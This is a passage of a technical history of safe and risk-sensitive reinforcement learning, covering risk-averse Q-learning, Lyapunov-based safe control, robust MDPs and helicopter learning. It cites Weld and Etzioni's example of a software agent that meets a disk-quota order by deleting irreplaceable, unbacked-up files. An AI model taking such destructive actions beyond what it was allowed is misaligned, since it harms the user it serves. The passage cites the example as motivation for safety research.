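The parameter $\kappa$ lies between −1 and 1. At zero, the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning. At 0.5, a bad surprise moves the estimate three times as far as a good surprise of the same size. Negative values make the agent seek risk. The estimate settles where the weighted upward and downward adjustments balance. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 20, it settles at $10(1-\kappa)$, so an agent with $\kappa = 0.1$ is indifferent between the coin and a guaranteed 9.

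For the ambitious turbine policy, with each day again a separate decision, the rule gives these values:

| $\kappa$ | Weight of a bad surprise relative to a good one | Value of the ambitious policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 99.7 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 82.2 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −51 |
| 0.99 | 199 | −564 |

The cautious policy is worth 100 whatever $\kappa$ is, so the agent switches to it when $\kappa$ reaches about 0.09. The rule also avoids the main fault of variance, because it never penalizes a policy for unusually high returns. A policy that earns 100 on 99% of days and 1,112 on the other 1% is worth about 103 at $\kappa = 0.5$.

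The effect of $\kappa$ depends on the task, however. If the wreck comes once in 1,000 days instead of once in 100, the agent keeps running the ambitious policy until $\kappa$ reaches about 0.85. An engineer who wants to rule out a rare disaster therefore has to know roughly how rare it is, which was already a problem when setting a penalty. Law notes more generally that one has to choose $\kappa$ carefully for each environment.

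Neuneier and Mihatsch found that their rule converges with probability one under the usual conditions if the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and action. The argument starts from value iteration, which applies the average update to all the estimates at once. Each such sweep shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most

$$1 - \alpha(1-|\kappa|)(1-\gamma)$$

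of its previous size. This factor is below 1 whenever $|\kappa|$ is, so every starting point leads to the same unique solution. It also shows what caution costs in computation. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is 0.95 at $\kappa = 0$ and 0.995 at $\kappa = 0.9$, so the number of sweeps that guarantees a halving of the error goes from 14 to 139. A larger step size makes up for some of this.

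It is harder to say what objective the solution optimizes. As $\kappa$ approaches 0, the policy's expected return approaches the highest possible, and as $\kappa$ approaches 1, its worst-case return approaches the best achievable worst case. García and Fernández say that the method has the same limiting behaviour as exponential utility, while Delétang and colleagues say that the two have no formal correspondence. Both can be right, because the two criteria agree at the extremes and differ in between. The weight in $\chi_\kappa$ depends only on whether a surprise is good or bad, whereas exponential utility magnifies large losses far more than small ones. Neuneier and Mihatsch left the connection to utility theory for future work.

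Delétang and colleagues later used a smooth weight that grows with the size of a bad surprise. If the quantity the agent is estimating has a Gaussian distribution, their rule settles exactly on the certain equivalent under exponential utility. When they tested it on 4,000 uniformly distributed samples, it settled on the wrong values. The certain equivalent of a Gaussian is the mean plus $b/2$ times the variance, so their guarantee covers only a case where mean and variance already describe the risk completely, which excludes a turbine that usually runs well and occasionally breaks.

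### A share price designed to crash

Neuneier and Mihatsch tested their algorithm on an invented share price that moves between 1 and 2. The price tends to rise, but the higher it gets, the more likely it is to drop suddenly. At each step, the agent holds either cash, which earns nothing, or the share, which earns the relative change in price. Buying the share incurs a fixed fee and a proportional one. Without these fees, today's choice would have no effect on tomorrow's, and the agent would only have to predict the next price.

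Neuneier and Mihatsch trained the agent on 2,000 data points with various values of the risk parameter $\kappa$. At 0.3, the policy differed from the risk-neutral one only when the agent held cash and would have had to pay fees to buy the share. At 0.8, it was also more cautious when the agent already held the share. At 0.9, it chose the share in only five cases. At 1, the pure worst-case criterion, it never chose the share because the price could always fall. They took this as evidence that the criterion is useless for many tasks.

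They then picked a starting point from which a crash was likely and ran the finished policies for $\kappa$ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4 over 10,000 price paths. The higher values of $\kappa$ led to fewer losses, while the distribution of gains hardly changed. The rule is meant to produce this asymmetry, and a penalty on variance would not be expected to. But because they had designed the price series to favour caution and didn't run a variance-penalised agent for comparison, the experiment is much stronger evidence that the mechanism works than that anyone should use it.

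Researchers later took up the rule in psychology, where it remains in use. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) generalised it by applying a utility function to the temporal-difference error, and the resulting model fitted people's choices significantly better than ordinary Q-learning. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises to model how people choose among three options.

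### Borkar and Sato

Vivek Borkar showed in 2001 and 2002 that exponential utility could be combined with model-free learning. García and Fernández call his variant of Q-learning a notable exception in a literature that otherwise assumed a known model. Roughly, the agent stores exponentials instead of their logarithms. Sums of rewards then become products of exponentials, and because there is no logarithm outside the expectation, the agent can again learn from single samples. *A Learning Algorithm for Risk-Sensitive Cost* (2008) extended this work from tables to linear approximations and continuous states, with a proof of convergence. In both versions, a few rare days still determine most of the estimate.

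Sato and colleagues went back to Markowitz's objective, the mean minus a price on the variance. An agent that follows a fixed policy can learn the variance of its return in much the same way as it learns the mean. Besides the estimated mean $V(s)$, it keeps an estimate $M(s)$ of the average squared return, and after each step it moves that estimate towards

$$r^2 + 2\gamma r V(s') + \gamma^2 M(s')$$

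The variance is then $M(s) - V(s)^2$.

García and Fernández object that Sato's approach assumes Gaussian returns, which are rare in practice. The ambitious turbine policy, for example, has a mean return of about 102 and a standard deviation of about 101, so a return of −900 is almost ten standard deviations below the mean. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would produce a return that low less than once in $10^{22}$ days, but the policy produces one about every hundred days.

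### Risk without safe learning

Judging by citations, there was a small line of research on risk by the late 1990s. Neuneier and Mihatsch's 1998 paper has eight references and cites four of them, including Heger's, for work on criteria other than the expected return. Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm. But these researchers had no common test problem. Heger used an example with three states, Neuneier and Mihatsch used an invented share price, and Gaskett used a cliff.

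This work was also narrower than safety, because all of these methods treated risk as a property of the return, whether its lowest value, its variance or its shortfalls against what the agent expected. An accident mattered only through its effect on the return. Peter Geibel soon objected that a policy can have little variance and still be dangerous.

The aim was a final policy that handled risk well, and accidents during training were mostly acceptable. This was reasonable for an investor. Neuneier and Mihatsch assumed that the agent's trades don't move the market, so it could practise on historical prices without losing real money. In each training trial, their algorithm picked a price and an investment at random. A turbine operator can't train an agent this way, because records of cautious operation don't show what would have happened at higher power.

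Law reports that in their 2002 journal article Neuneier and Mihatsch suggested keeping $\kappa$ small until the algorithm converges and raising it in later runs. This makes sense if only the final policy matters, since an agent that is cautious from the start may never learn which of the actions it avoids are actually risky. But on a real machine, the agent would be least cautious early in training, when it had learned the least.

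A risk-averse objective gives some protection during learning, because an agent that reacts strongly to an unexpectedly bad outcome is slower to repeat the action that caused it, but this protection begins only after the bad outcome has happened. Law complained in 2005 that learning agents were still "blind to the risk of actions during learning" and that they learned over many "reincarnations", which real life rarely allows. She also objected to changing the estimates at all, because once pessimism distorts them, the agent no longer has the true long-term value of its actions and still can't distinguish an action that is merely poor in the long run from one that could be fatal at the next step. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel (2008) listed protecting the agent during learning and making its policy more robust as separate reasons for making it sensitive to risk.

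## Early attempts to keep the learner itself safe, 1994 to 2002

Other researchers kept the objective unchanged and restricted what the agent could do. If every available action is acceptable, the agent can explore from its first step and doesn't have to learn from accidents. But someone has to know beforehand which actions are acceptable.

### Harm as a limit on plans

Weld and Etzioni (1994) took the title of *The First Law of Robotics* from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They described the paper as a call to arms, because they expected society to reject autonomous agents unless researchers could make them safe. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

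Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni considered giving the agent a score for every outcome, harm included, but chose constraints because an agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every possible plan. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent to make a stated condition false, such as "every file either still exists or is on tape". Before the agent adds a deletion to its plan, it checks whether the deletion would violate the constraint. If the file isn't on tape, the agent has to back it up first or free the space some other way, and if it can do neither, it refuses the order. A weaker "restore" constraint only requires the agent to tidy up afterwards, for example by compressing files again, and a direct order can override it.

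This agent plans but doesn't learn. Weld and Etzioni assumed that it has complete and correct information, its actions have predictable effects, and nothing else changes the world. A reinforcement learning agent usually can't check a deletion in this way, because it hasn't yet learned what deleting does. Their call drew at least one direct reply, though only after seven years, in Pynadath and Tambe's *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001).

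### A robot that mixes two safe controllers

In the same year, Singh, Barto and colleagues applied a similar idea to an agent that learns, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*. They wrote that an agent should maintain a minimum level of performance during learning, "a topic not addressed by prior RL research".

Their simulated robot had to reach a goal quickly without touching the walls. They gave it two ready-made controllers. One steers the robot directly away from walls, and the other runs it alongside them. Each follows the downhill slope of a harmonic function, a kind of surface with no dips except at the goal, so the robot can't get stuck on the way. The agent only learns how to mix the two. In each state $s$ it picks a number $k(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the robot follows

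$$[1-k(s)]\,\pi_D(s) + k(s)\,\pi_N(s)$$

where $\pi_D$ is the controller that avoids walls and $\pi_N$ is the one that runs alongside them. At a wall, $\pi_D$ points straight away from it and $\pi_N$ points along it, so no mixture points into it. The two could cancel out and leave the robot stranded only if they pointed in exactly opposite directions and the agent chose exactly the wrong proportion, which the algorithm can check for.

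In an environment of two rooms joined by a corridor, Singh and colleagues compared this with ordinary Q-learning, in which the agent chose the robot's accelerations directly. The ordinary agent needed more than 20,000 trials to match what the mixing agent achieved in 100, and it hit the walls more than 200 times. Its final solution was 6% better than the mixing agent's, but Singh and colleagues called the mixing agent's loss an appropriate trade-off for many problems.

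The guarantee holds only for a robot that can change direction instantly. The simulated robot had limited acceleration, so it could in principle slide into a wall while its controller steered away. Singh and colleagues say that the design still reduces the risk, but they don't report how often the mixing agent crashed.

### Uncertain models and checked changes

Two other approaches needed less knowledge of which actions were safe. Jeff Schneider presented *Exploiting model uncertainty estimates for safe dynamic control learning* at the NIPS machine learning conference in 1996. An agent that learns a model of its environment can also estimate how reliable that model is and act cautiously where it has little data. Perkins and Barto group his method with that of Neuneier and Mihatsch because both produce risk-averse controllers by taking into account how much outcomes vary, and neither comes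 with a guarantee.

Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) put a check between learning and acting. When the learner proposes a change to its policy, a program called a model checker searches the agent's possible behaviours under the new policy for violations of a stated property. The agent adopts the change only if the checker finds none. This allows the learner to propose any change, but Perkins and Barto pointed out that model checking works best when the number of states is finite. They doubted that it would carry over to systems such as robot arms, whose positions and speeds vary continuously.

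### Lyapunov functions

Perkins and Barto, at the University of Massachusetts, wanted a guarantee for continuous systems that would hold whatever the learner did. They based it on the Russian mathematician A. M. Lyapunov's method for proving that a system settles down, which doesn't require calculating the system's exact path. For example, a ball rolling on a flat surface must eventually stop because it loses energy to friction, even if nobody can say where. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that, like the ball's energy, keeps falling as the system moves toward a target.

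Control engineers normally design one controller that lowers the function's value. Perkins and Barto proposed designing several and letting the agent choose among them. If each controller lowers the value from every state outside the target, any sequence of choices also lowers it, even a random one. They first worked this out with a colleague in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000), followed it with two conference papers in 2001, and gave the full account in their 2002 journal article.

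That article defines five properties that a designer might want, for a set of states $T$:

1. Remain in $T$: if the system starts in $T$, it never leaves.
2. Reach $T$: the system enters $T$ at some point.
3. Reach and remain in $T$: from some point on, the system is always in $T$.
4. Infinite time in $T$: the system may leave $T$ but always comes back.
5. Converge to $T$: the distance between the system and $T$ shrinks to zero.

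Each property can hold for certain or with probability one. Only the first property is a safety constraint in the everyday sense, with $T$ as the set of safe states. The others describe a controller that reliably does its job. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system with infinitely many states has any of these properties, so Perkins and Barto designed the agent in a way that guarantees them.

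Their Theorem 1 concerns a function $L$ that is positive everywhere outside $T$. Suppose that from every state $s$ outside $T$, whichever available action the agent takes and whatever happens next, the new state $s'$ is either in $T$ or satisfies

$$L(s) - L(s') \ge \Delta$$

for some fixed $\Delta > 0$. Then from any state $s_t$ outside $T$, the system enters $T$ within $k = \lceil L(s_t)/\Delta \rceil$ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

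The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that $k$ steps go by and the system hasn't entered $T$. Then $L$ has fallen by at least $\Delta$ at every step, so

$$L(s_{t+k}) \le L(s_t) - k\Delta \le 0$$

But $L$ is positive outside $T$, so the system must have entered $T$. If $L$ starts at 7.5 and falls by at least 1 per step outside $T$, it would be −0.5 or lower after eight steps outside $T$. That is impossible, so the system reaches $T$ within eight steps.

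This argument doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. The bound is the same whether the agent uses Q-learning or Sarsa, explores at random, or has estimates that never converge.

For the gas turbine, $L$ could be the humming itself, with $T$ as the states in which it is below 1. When the fuel is at or below 0.45, each step reduces the humming by at least 10%, so by at least 0.1 as long as it is 1 or more. Suppose the turbine is at fuel 0.45 with humming at 4, and the agent is free to choose any action that doesn't take the fuel above 0.45. By the theorem, the humming drops below 1 within 40 steps. (In fact 14 are enough, because the reductions are larger while the humming is loud.)

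Since $L$ never rises on the way to $T$, the system also stays in states where $L$ is no higher than at the start. Perkins and Barto treat this as the safety guarantee. It rules out a dangerous state only if that state has a higher $L$ than the starting state. A robot whose $L$ is its distance from the target could satisfy the theorem and still drive into a pit halfway there.

### When the number falls only some of the time

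Random disturbances can mean that no action is certain to lower $L$. Theorem 2 therefore requires only that $L$ have an upper limit and some fixed chance of falling at each step. The system then reaches $T$ with probability one, because $L$ will eventually fall enough times in a row.

The designs in the 2000 report show that "eventually" can be a very long time. Perkins and colleagues described two designs that give the learner more freedom than Theorem 1 does. In both, a trusted controller that always lowers $L$ takes over at random on some steps, and the learner controls the rest. In the stricter design, the learner may not raise $L$.

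Suppose again that $L$ is at most 7.5 and that the trusted controller takes over on 20% of steps, lowering $L$ by 1 each time. In the stricter arrangement, where the learner may not raise $L$, the controller needs eight turns in total to reach the target, which takes 40 steps on average. If the learner may raise $L$, in the worst case it can undo all progress between turns, so the controller needs eight turns in a row. That takes about 488,000 steps on average, although both arrangements reach the target with probability one.

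### The pendulum

Perkins and Barto ran ten experiments, all simulated. In the first four, the agent had to swing a pendulum up from rest and balance it upright in the shortest possible time. The motor's maximum torque was 0.225, less than a quarter of the strongest pull of gravity, so the agent had to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. With $\theta$ for the angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ for the speed of rotation and $u$ for the torque, the energy and its rate of change are

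$$E = 1 + \cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\dot\theta^2, \qquad \dot E = \dot\theta\, u$$

The energy $E$ is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright. Once $E$ reaches 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum coasts to the top. So $L = 2 - E$ works as a Lyapunov function, and pushing in the direction of motion lowers $L$. Perkins and Barto designed a strong and a weak controller that push this way, adjusted so that the pendulum can't stall where the motor and gravity balance.

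Each of the four experiments used less of this knowledge than the one before. In each experiment, 25 agents learned for 20,000 trials using a version of Sarsa with 10% random actions. After every learning trial, the agent ran a test trial without random actions. No trial lasted longer than 900 seconds.

| Actions available to the agent | First 10 tests that reached the goal | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 learning trials | Mean time, last 1,000 tests |
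|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.2 s | 21.0 s |
| The same two, plus full torque in either direction | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 21.0 s | 19.8 s |
| Full torque in either direction | 82.4% | 222 s | 21.4 s | 19.5 s |
| Full torque in either direction, plus a controller for balancing near the top | 50.4% | 584 s | 22.3 s | 18.7 s |

Only the agent restricted to energy-raising controllers reached the goal in every trial, and its slowest trial took 35.2 seconds. Adding safe actions without removing the others did not guarantee success. With all four actions available, some test trials ran out of time, because an agent could keep choosing full torque in one direction and send the pendulum around the same loop forever.

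That agent did better early on while it was exploring, averaging 35.8 seconds in its first ten learning trials, because a random action sometimes broke the loop. Perkins and Barto apply Theorem 2 here and put the chance of an energy-raising action at 0.1 per step. It should be 0.05, since only two of the four equally likely random actions raise the energy, but the conclusion is the same.

The restricted agent ended up about 12% slower in tests than the agent with the least built-in knowledge, because it always had to push in the direction of motion. A faster policy sometimes pushes against the motion to turn the pendulum around sooner. But the restricted agent was slightly faster in the final learning trials, when both agents were still taking random actions. The restriction therefore slowed it only once exploration stopped, much as Sarsa's longer route did on the cliff grid.

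These experiments are better evidence of reliability than of safety. Perkins and Barto's explicit safety constraint was that the pendulum's energy must never exceed 2, because spinning too fast could damage equipment. In the first three experiments, the motor switched to coasting as soon as the energy reached 2, so all three agents met the constraint, including the one with no energy-raising controllers. The agents differed in how reliably they got the pendulum to the top, and failing to do so wasted time.

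### A noisy pendulum and a robot arm

In the next two experiments, random disturbances kept knocking the pendulum away from upright, and the agent had to keep it near the top for as much of 999 seconds as possible. Perkins and Barto concede that the guarantees are very weak here, because the disturbances alone will eventually push the pendulum to the top under any controller. Controllers built to return the pendulum to the top still helped. In the first test, an agent with these controllers spent 468 seconds away from the top, while an agent with plain torques spent 922. By the last 100 tests the figures were 193 and 203, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

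The last four experiments used a simulated arm with three joints, with and without noise. The agent received a penalty that combined distance from the goal position with the torque used. Without noise, the agent restricted to actions that lowered a Lyapunov function averaged a penalty of 445 in early tests, compared with 2,219 for an agent without the restriction. The unrestricted agent's average was lower in the final tests, at 284 against 320, but higher in the final learning trials, at 442 against 353. The gap was largest in the worst single test trial, at 2,412 for the restricted agent and 244,510 for the unrestricted one.

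### What the designer has to know

Perkins and Barto admit that finding a suitable Lyapunov function may not be easy and that the restriction may exclude better policies. The turbine illustrates both problems. With humming as $L$, Theorem 1 restricts the agent only while the humming is 1 or more. Below that, the agent could raise the fuel to 0.8, and by the time the humming passed 1, no single action would lower it. The designer would need a cleverer function of both fuel and humming, or have to cap the fuel at 0.45 permanently. The cap is safe but limits the reward to 0.81 per step, whereas the best policy averages 1.166.

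They also admitted that they knew the system's equations in all their examples, so the agent could have learned in simulation, where safety during learning isn't an issue. The method is therefore most useful when the designer knows enough to find a Lyapunov function but not enough to simulate the system accurately. For example, a designer can know that friction will stop a ball without knowing how rough the floor is. For such partly known systems, they suggested looking for a single Lyapunov function that works for a whole class of systems, and conjectured that the same approach would then apply. They didn't test this, and Lyapunov functions didn't become prominent in safe reinforcement learning again until 2018.

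The approach works for bringing a system to a target, holding it there or making it follow a path, but it is less obvious which number should keep falling when a software agent manages somebody's files.

Perkins and Barto open by citing Singh and colleagues, Weld and Etzioni, Schneider, Neuneier and Mihatsch, and Gordon as evidence of growing attention to safety and reliability. So by 2002 at least one paper had connected the work on risk with the work on safe actions. But much of the work on safe actions came from one department, since Barto had also co-written the 1994 robot paper and its other two Massachusetts authors were in his department.

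### The Safe Learning Agents symposium

The 2002 symposium was a chance to bring in more people. AAAI held it at Stanford from 25 to 27 March, one of nine in its spring series. Steve Chien gave an invited talk, *Learning Space Exploration Agents*. Few contributors used "safe" in Perkins and Barto's sense.

In *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents*, Jensen and Lesser (2002) called a group of agents safe if an improvement by one agent can never make the whole system worse. In their example, ten agents share a processor with a capacity of 100 units. Switching between agents uses 2 units per agent, which leaves 80 for useful work. If an eleventh agent joins for its own benefit, only 78 are left. Nothing has crashed and each agent has learned successfully, so neither a Lyapunov function nor a risk-averse objective for the individual agent would address the problem.

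In *What Monkeys See and Don't Do*, Bryson and Hauser (2001) wanted learning that doesn't disrupt behaviour that already works. They thought that "safe" and "adaptive" were generally in opposition, and suggested that the odd limits on what monkeys learn might have evolved to resolve this conflict. For example, some adult primates keep reaching straight for food through the wall of a transparent box, even though the box is open at the side. The paper summarised a funding proposal.

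In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) treated safety as a delegation problem, in which a user must motivate an agent with different values to serve the user's aims. Another researcher required that an agent still be able to solve every problem it could solve before it learned.

The AAAI paper *Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!* challenged Perkins and Barto most directly. It defined a safe learning agent as one whose learned behaviour people can predict and analyse. It described reinforcement learning as a poor basis for safe systems because the learned behaviour emerges from many small numerical updates. Instead, it recommended methods that learn explicit logical rules, such as inductive logic programming, which infers general rules from examples and background knowledge.

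The argument has some force, since nobody can work out a policy by reading a large table of estimates, let alone a neural network. But it depends on the assumption that keeping an agent safe requires predicting what it will do. Perkins and Barto didn't try to predict their agent, which they treated as a black box. They could still prove where the pendulum would end up because they had designed every action the agent could choose.

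Choosing between logic and reinforcement learning also turned out to be less necessary. In *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020) asked again whether inductive logic programming could be safer than neural networks, and found that it offers a convenient way to specify what the system should do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues combine logic with reinforcement learning, using a logical specification of safety to stop an agent from taking unsafe actions.

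It is unclear whether the 2002 symposium had a direct successor. Two later workshops covered some of the same ground, but nothing obvious links either one to the symposium. The ICLR machine learning conference hosted a Safe ML workshop in 2019, and *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) lists safe exploration among the workshop's topics, alongside reward hacking, fairness and verification. Leech and colleagues presented their paper at SafeAI, a workshop held with AAAI's 2021 conference.

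## Policy search, robustness and learning to fly helicopters, 2001 to 2011

Perkins and Barto's pendulum and robot arm existed only in simulation, so a failed trial did no damage. Roboticists who used policy search often intended their policies for real machines. The method suits robots fairly well because a small change to the parameters of a working policy usually produces a similar, smooth movement, whereas independent random actions at every step can shake a machine badly. But the only direct way to evaluate new parameters is to run the policy for a whole trial, and one bad choice can destroy the machine.

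The turbine rule that raises the fuel at or below 0.4 and cuts it above that earns about 0.73 per step. Raising the threshold to 0.45 increases this to about 0.91, and raising it to 0.5 gives about 1.10 over the first 20 steps. A search that scores policies on 20-step trials would keep both changes. But with the threshold at 0.5, the humming grows by 10% every two steps, and damage begins after about 90 steps. A longer trial would reveal the problem only by damaging the turbine.

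Most researchers in this position took ordinary engineering precautions. They searched for a policy using a model of the machine, started from a controller that already worked, or did both. Safety was a reason to prefer one method over another, but they seldom measured it or stated it as a separate problem.

### A controller for many possible helicopters

In *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods* (2001), Bagnell and Schneider learned a controller for a real helicopter at Carnegie Mellon University. Model-based methods usually fit the single most likely model to the data and then plan as if it were true. A search for the best policy can then find one that works only because of the model's errors.

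Bagnell and Schneider scored each controller by its average performance over a probability distribution of helicopter models. Their method draws many plausible models, simulates the controller on each, and adjusts the controller's parameters to improve the average result. Bad settings crash only simulated helicopters during this search, and settings that work on just one model get a low score.

For example, suppose each step multiplies the turbine's humming by exactly 2 times the fuel level, but the engineer doesn't know the factor is 2, and 1.7, 1.9 and 2.1 are equally plausible given the data. The controller holds the fuel constant for 100 steps. At fuel 0.5, it earns 100 if the factor is 1.7 or 1.9. If the factor is 2.1, the humming grows by 5% per step and the total is only about 28. At fuel 0.45, the controller earns 81 in all three cases. An engineer who trusts the middle estimate would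 choose 0.5, but 0.45 has the higher average over the three models, at 81 compared with 76.

Averaging over models doesn't guarantee safety, though. If the run lasts 90 steps instead of 100, fuel 0.5 has the better average, 81 against 73, even though the last three steps cause damage if the factor is 2.1.

Bagnell and Schneider wrote that earlier work had shown that maximising the average over uncertain models leads to safer and more robust controllers. They also briefly considered criteria that put more emphasis on robustness or exploration. They then flew the helicopter with the learned controller, which they reported was robust and performed well. The flight is good evidence that the controller worked, but it doesn't show that a controller tuned on the single most likely model would have crashed.

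The 2015 survey by García and Fernández lists a paper by Bagnell and Schneider, *Robustness and exploration in policy-search based reinforcement learning*, on pages 544 to 551 of the proceedings of the 2008 International Conference on Machine Learning. Those pages contain an unrelated paper, *Transfer of Samples in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, by Lazaric, Restelli and Bonarini. The listed title closely resembles the wording of the 2001 helicopter abstract, so the entry may refer to a version of that work, and it is not good evidence that this work continued in 2008.

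### Planning for the worst model

Three months after the helicopter paper, Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001), in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, replaced the average over models with the worst model. This is now called a robust Markov decision process. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition probabilities, and the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

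Unlike Heger's worst-case criterion, the robust criterion averages over the outcomes within the worst model. The ambitious turbine policy has a higher average than the cautious one when the chance of a wreck is below about 1.19% a day, so a robust agent accepts it if the chance is below that in every model in the set.

Bagnell and colleagues showed that finding the best policy for the worst model is NP-hard in general, but tractable if the set of models is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. They treated the problem as a game in which the opponent picks the model, which connected it to the minimax methods of control engineers. As with the other criteria, operations researchers had studied this one first. Satia and Lave published on decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973.

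With a separate set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for each state and action, dynamic programming needs only one change:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \right\}$$

The remaining difficulty was choosing sets large enough to make the policy robust but not so large that they made it needlessly conservative. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, argued that simple intervals around each probability describe statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They proposed including every model under which the observed data would be reasonably likely. The inner minimisation then reduces to a search over a single number, so robustness adds "practically no extra computing cost". Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain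 Transition Matrices*, gives the full account.

Suppose records from other plants cover 100 days of the ambitious policy without a wreck. If the chance of a wreck were 3% a day, such a record would still occur about 5% of the time. A robust agent that considers every model at least this likely to produce the record must therefore allow for a 3% daily chance. It values the ambitious policy at about 82 and chooses the cautious one. After 500 days without a wreck, the agent only has to allow for a 0.6% daily chance. The ambitious policy is then worth at least 106, so the agent switches to it.

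Robust planning protects an agent from the errors in its data, but it doesn't give the agent a safe way to reduce them by collecting those 500 days of data. If the agent has to gather its own data, it starts with the cautious policy, learns nothing more about the ambitious one, and never switches.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, identified an assumption behind the recursion and called it rectangularity. Under this assumption, the opponent's choice of probabilities in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states or at later times. Suppose a helicopter flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction, and each leg takes 14 minutes against the wind or 8 minutes with it. The round trip takes 22 minutes whichever way the wind blows. In a rectangular model the wind can reverse halfway, so the robust planner allows 28 minutes and would cancel the flight if the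 fuel lasted only 25. Iyengar conceded that the assumption isn't always appropriate, but without it the recursion no longer gives the right worst-case value.

These researchers mostly wrote about robustness and estimation error. For example, Bagnell (2004), in his thesis *Learning Decisions*, wanted policies that still work when the model doesn't capture the system's true dynamics. Someone looking for work on safe learning could easily have missed this literature, although a wrong model is one of the main reasons a learned policy causes an accident.

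### A walking robot that expects disturbances

In *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming*, Morimoto and Atkeson (2002) applied a related idea to a simulated two-legged robot 40 cm tall and 2 kg in weight. They cited work by Neuneier and Mihatsch and by Coraluppi and Marcus as sources for the idea.

Differential dynamic programming takes an existing trajectory, here the walk of a hand-tuned controller, and repeatedly improves it with quadratic approximations that are accurate near that trajectory. It also produces feedback rules for correcting small deviations. Morimoto and Atkeson added an imaginary opponent who pushes on the robot's joints. With $J$ for the ordinary cost, $u$ for the controller's torques and $w_i$ for the opponent's push at step $i$, the problem is

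$$\min_{u}\;\max_{w}\;\left[\,J(u,w) - \sum_i w_i^{\top} G\, w_i\,\right]$$

The matrix $G$ sets what the opponent pays for pushing. Smaller entries make pushing cheaper and the controller more conservative.

A one-step problem shows the effect. Suppose the robot is off course by 1, and an opponent can add a disturbance $w$. The penalty is $u^2$ for a correction $u$, plus $(1+u+w)^2$ for the error that remains. With no opponent, the best correction is −0.5. If the opponent incurs a penalty of $2w^2$ for its disturbance, the best correction is about −0.67. As the opponent's penalty falls towards $w^2$, the best correction approaches −1, which removes the whole error. The correction grows because the opponent would enlarge any error that remained.

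Morimoto and Atkeson then added joint friction that none of the controllers' models included. The torque costs below are averages over 100 steps, in hundredths of a squared newton-metre.

| Controller | Torque cost, no added friction | Torque cost, mild friction | Steps before falling, strong friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 7.50 | 8.97 | 49 |
| Optimised for the model | 3.54 | 5.23 | 24 |
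| Optimised against an opponent | 3.86 | 5.87 | over 1,000 |

The controller optimised for the model used the least torque but fell sooner under strong friction than the hand-tuned controller it started from. The controller optimised against an opponent used 9% more torque without added friction, and was still walking when the trial ended at 1,000 steps.

Morimoto and Atkeson noted that the robust walk also made it possible to collect data "without the robot falling down all the time". They used this data to estimate the missing friction and then optimised again, which cut the torque cost under strong friction from 17.1 to 11.3. This is a practical way to keep a cautious agent gathering better data, as long as the robust policy visits the conditions that the model gets wrong. But the test involved only one kind of disturbance, and they had chosen the settings, including $G$, to give the best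 results.

### Learning from a pilot

A group at Stanford also had a helicopter, and had already lost one to exploration. A human pilot had moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges to find the machine's limits, and the strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air. Abbeel and Ng (2005) describe the accident in a footnote to *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*.

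Their target was a family of algorithms that began with Kearns and Singh's E³. These algorithms deliberately steer towards states that the agent doesn't yet understand, until its model is accurate everywhere it can reach. This comes with a guarantee of near-optimal performance in a reasonable amount of time, but on a helicopter "everywhere it can reach" includes the ground. Abbeel and Ng proposed dropping deliberate exploration altogether:

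1. A teacher performs the task $N_T$ times. Record the states and actions, and average the total reward.
2. Fit a model to all the data so far.
3. Find a policy that is nearly optimal in that model.
4. Run the policy $k_1$ times on the real system and add the new data to the records.
5. If the policy's average reward is within $\alpha/2$ of the teacher's, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

Every policy the agent tries is therefore its best current attempt at the task.

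Their theorem assumes that the reward function is known, that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that each trial lasts a fixed number of steps $H$. The unknown dynamics must take one of two forms. Either there are finitely many states and actions, or the next state is

$$x_{t+1} = A\,\phi(x_t) + B\,u_t + w_t$$

where $\phi$ is a known function, $w_t$ is Gaussian noise, and the agent has to learn the matrices $A$ and $B$. Write $U(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy and $\pi_T$ for the teacher's policy. For any chosen $\alpha$ and $\delta$ above zero, if $N_T$ and $k_1$ are large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the final policy satisfies

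$$U(\pi) \ge U(\pi_T) - \alpha$$

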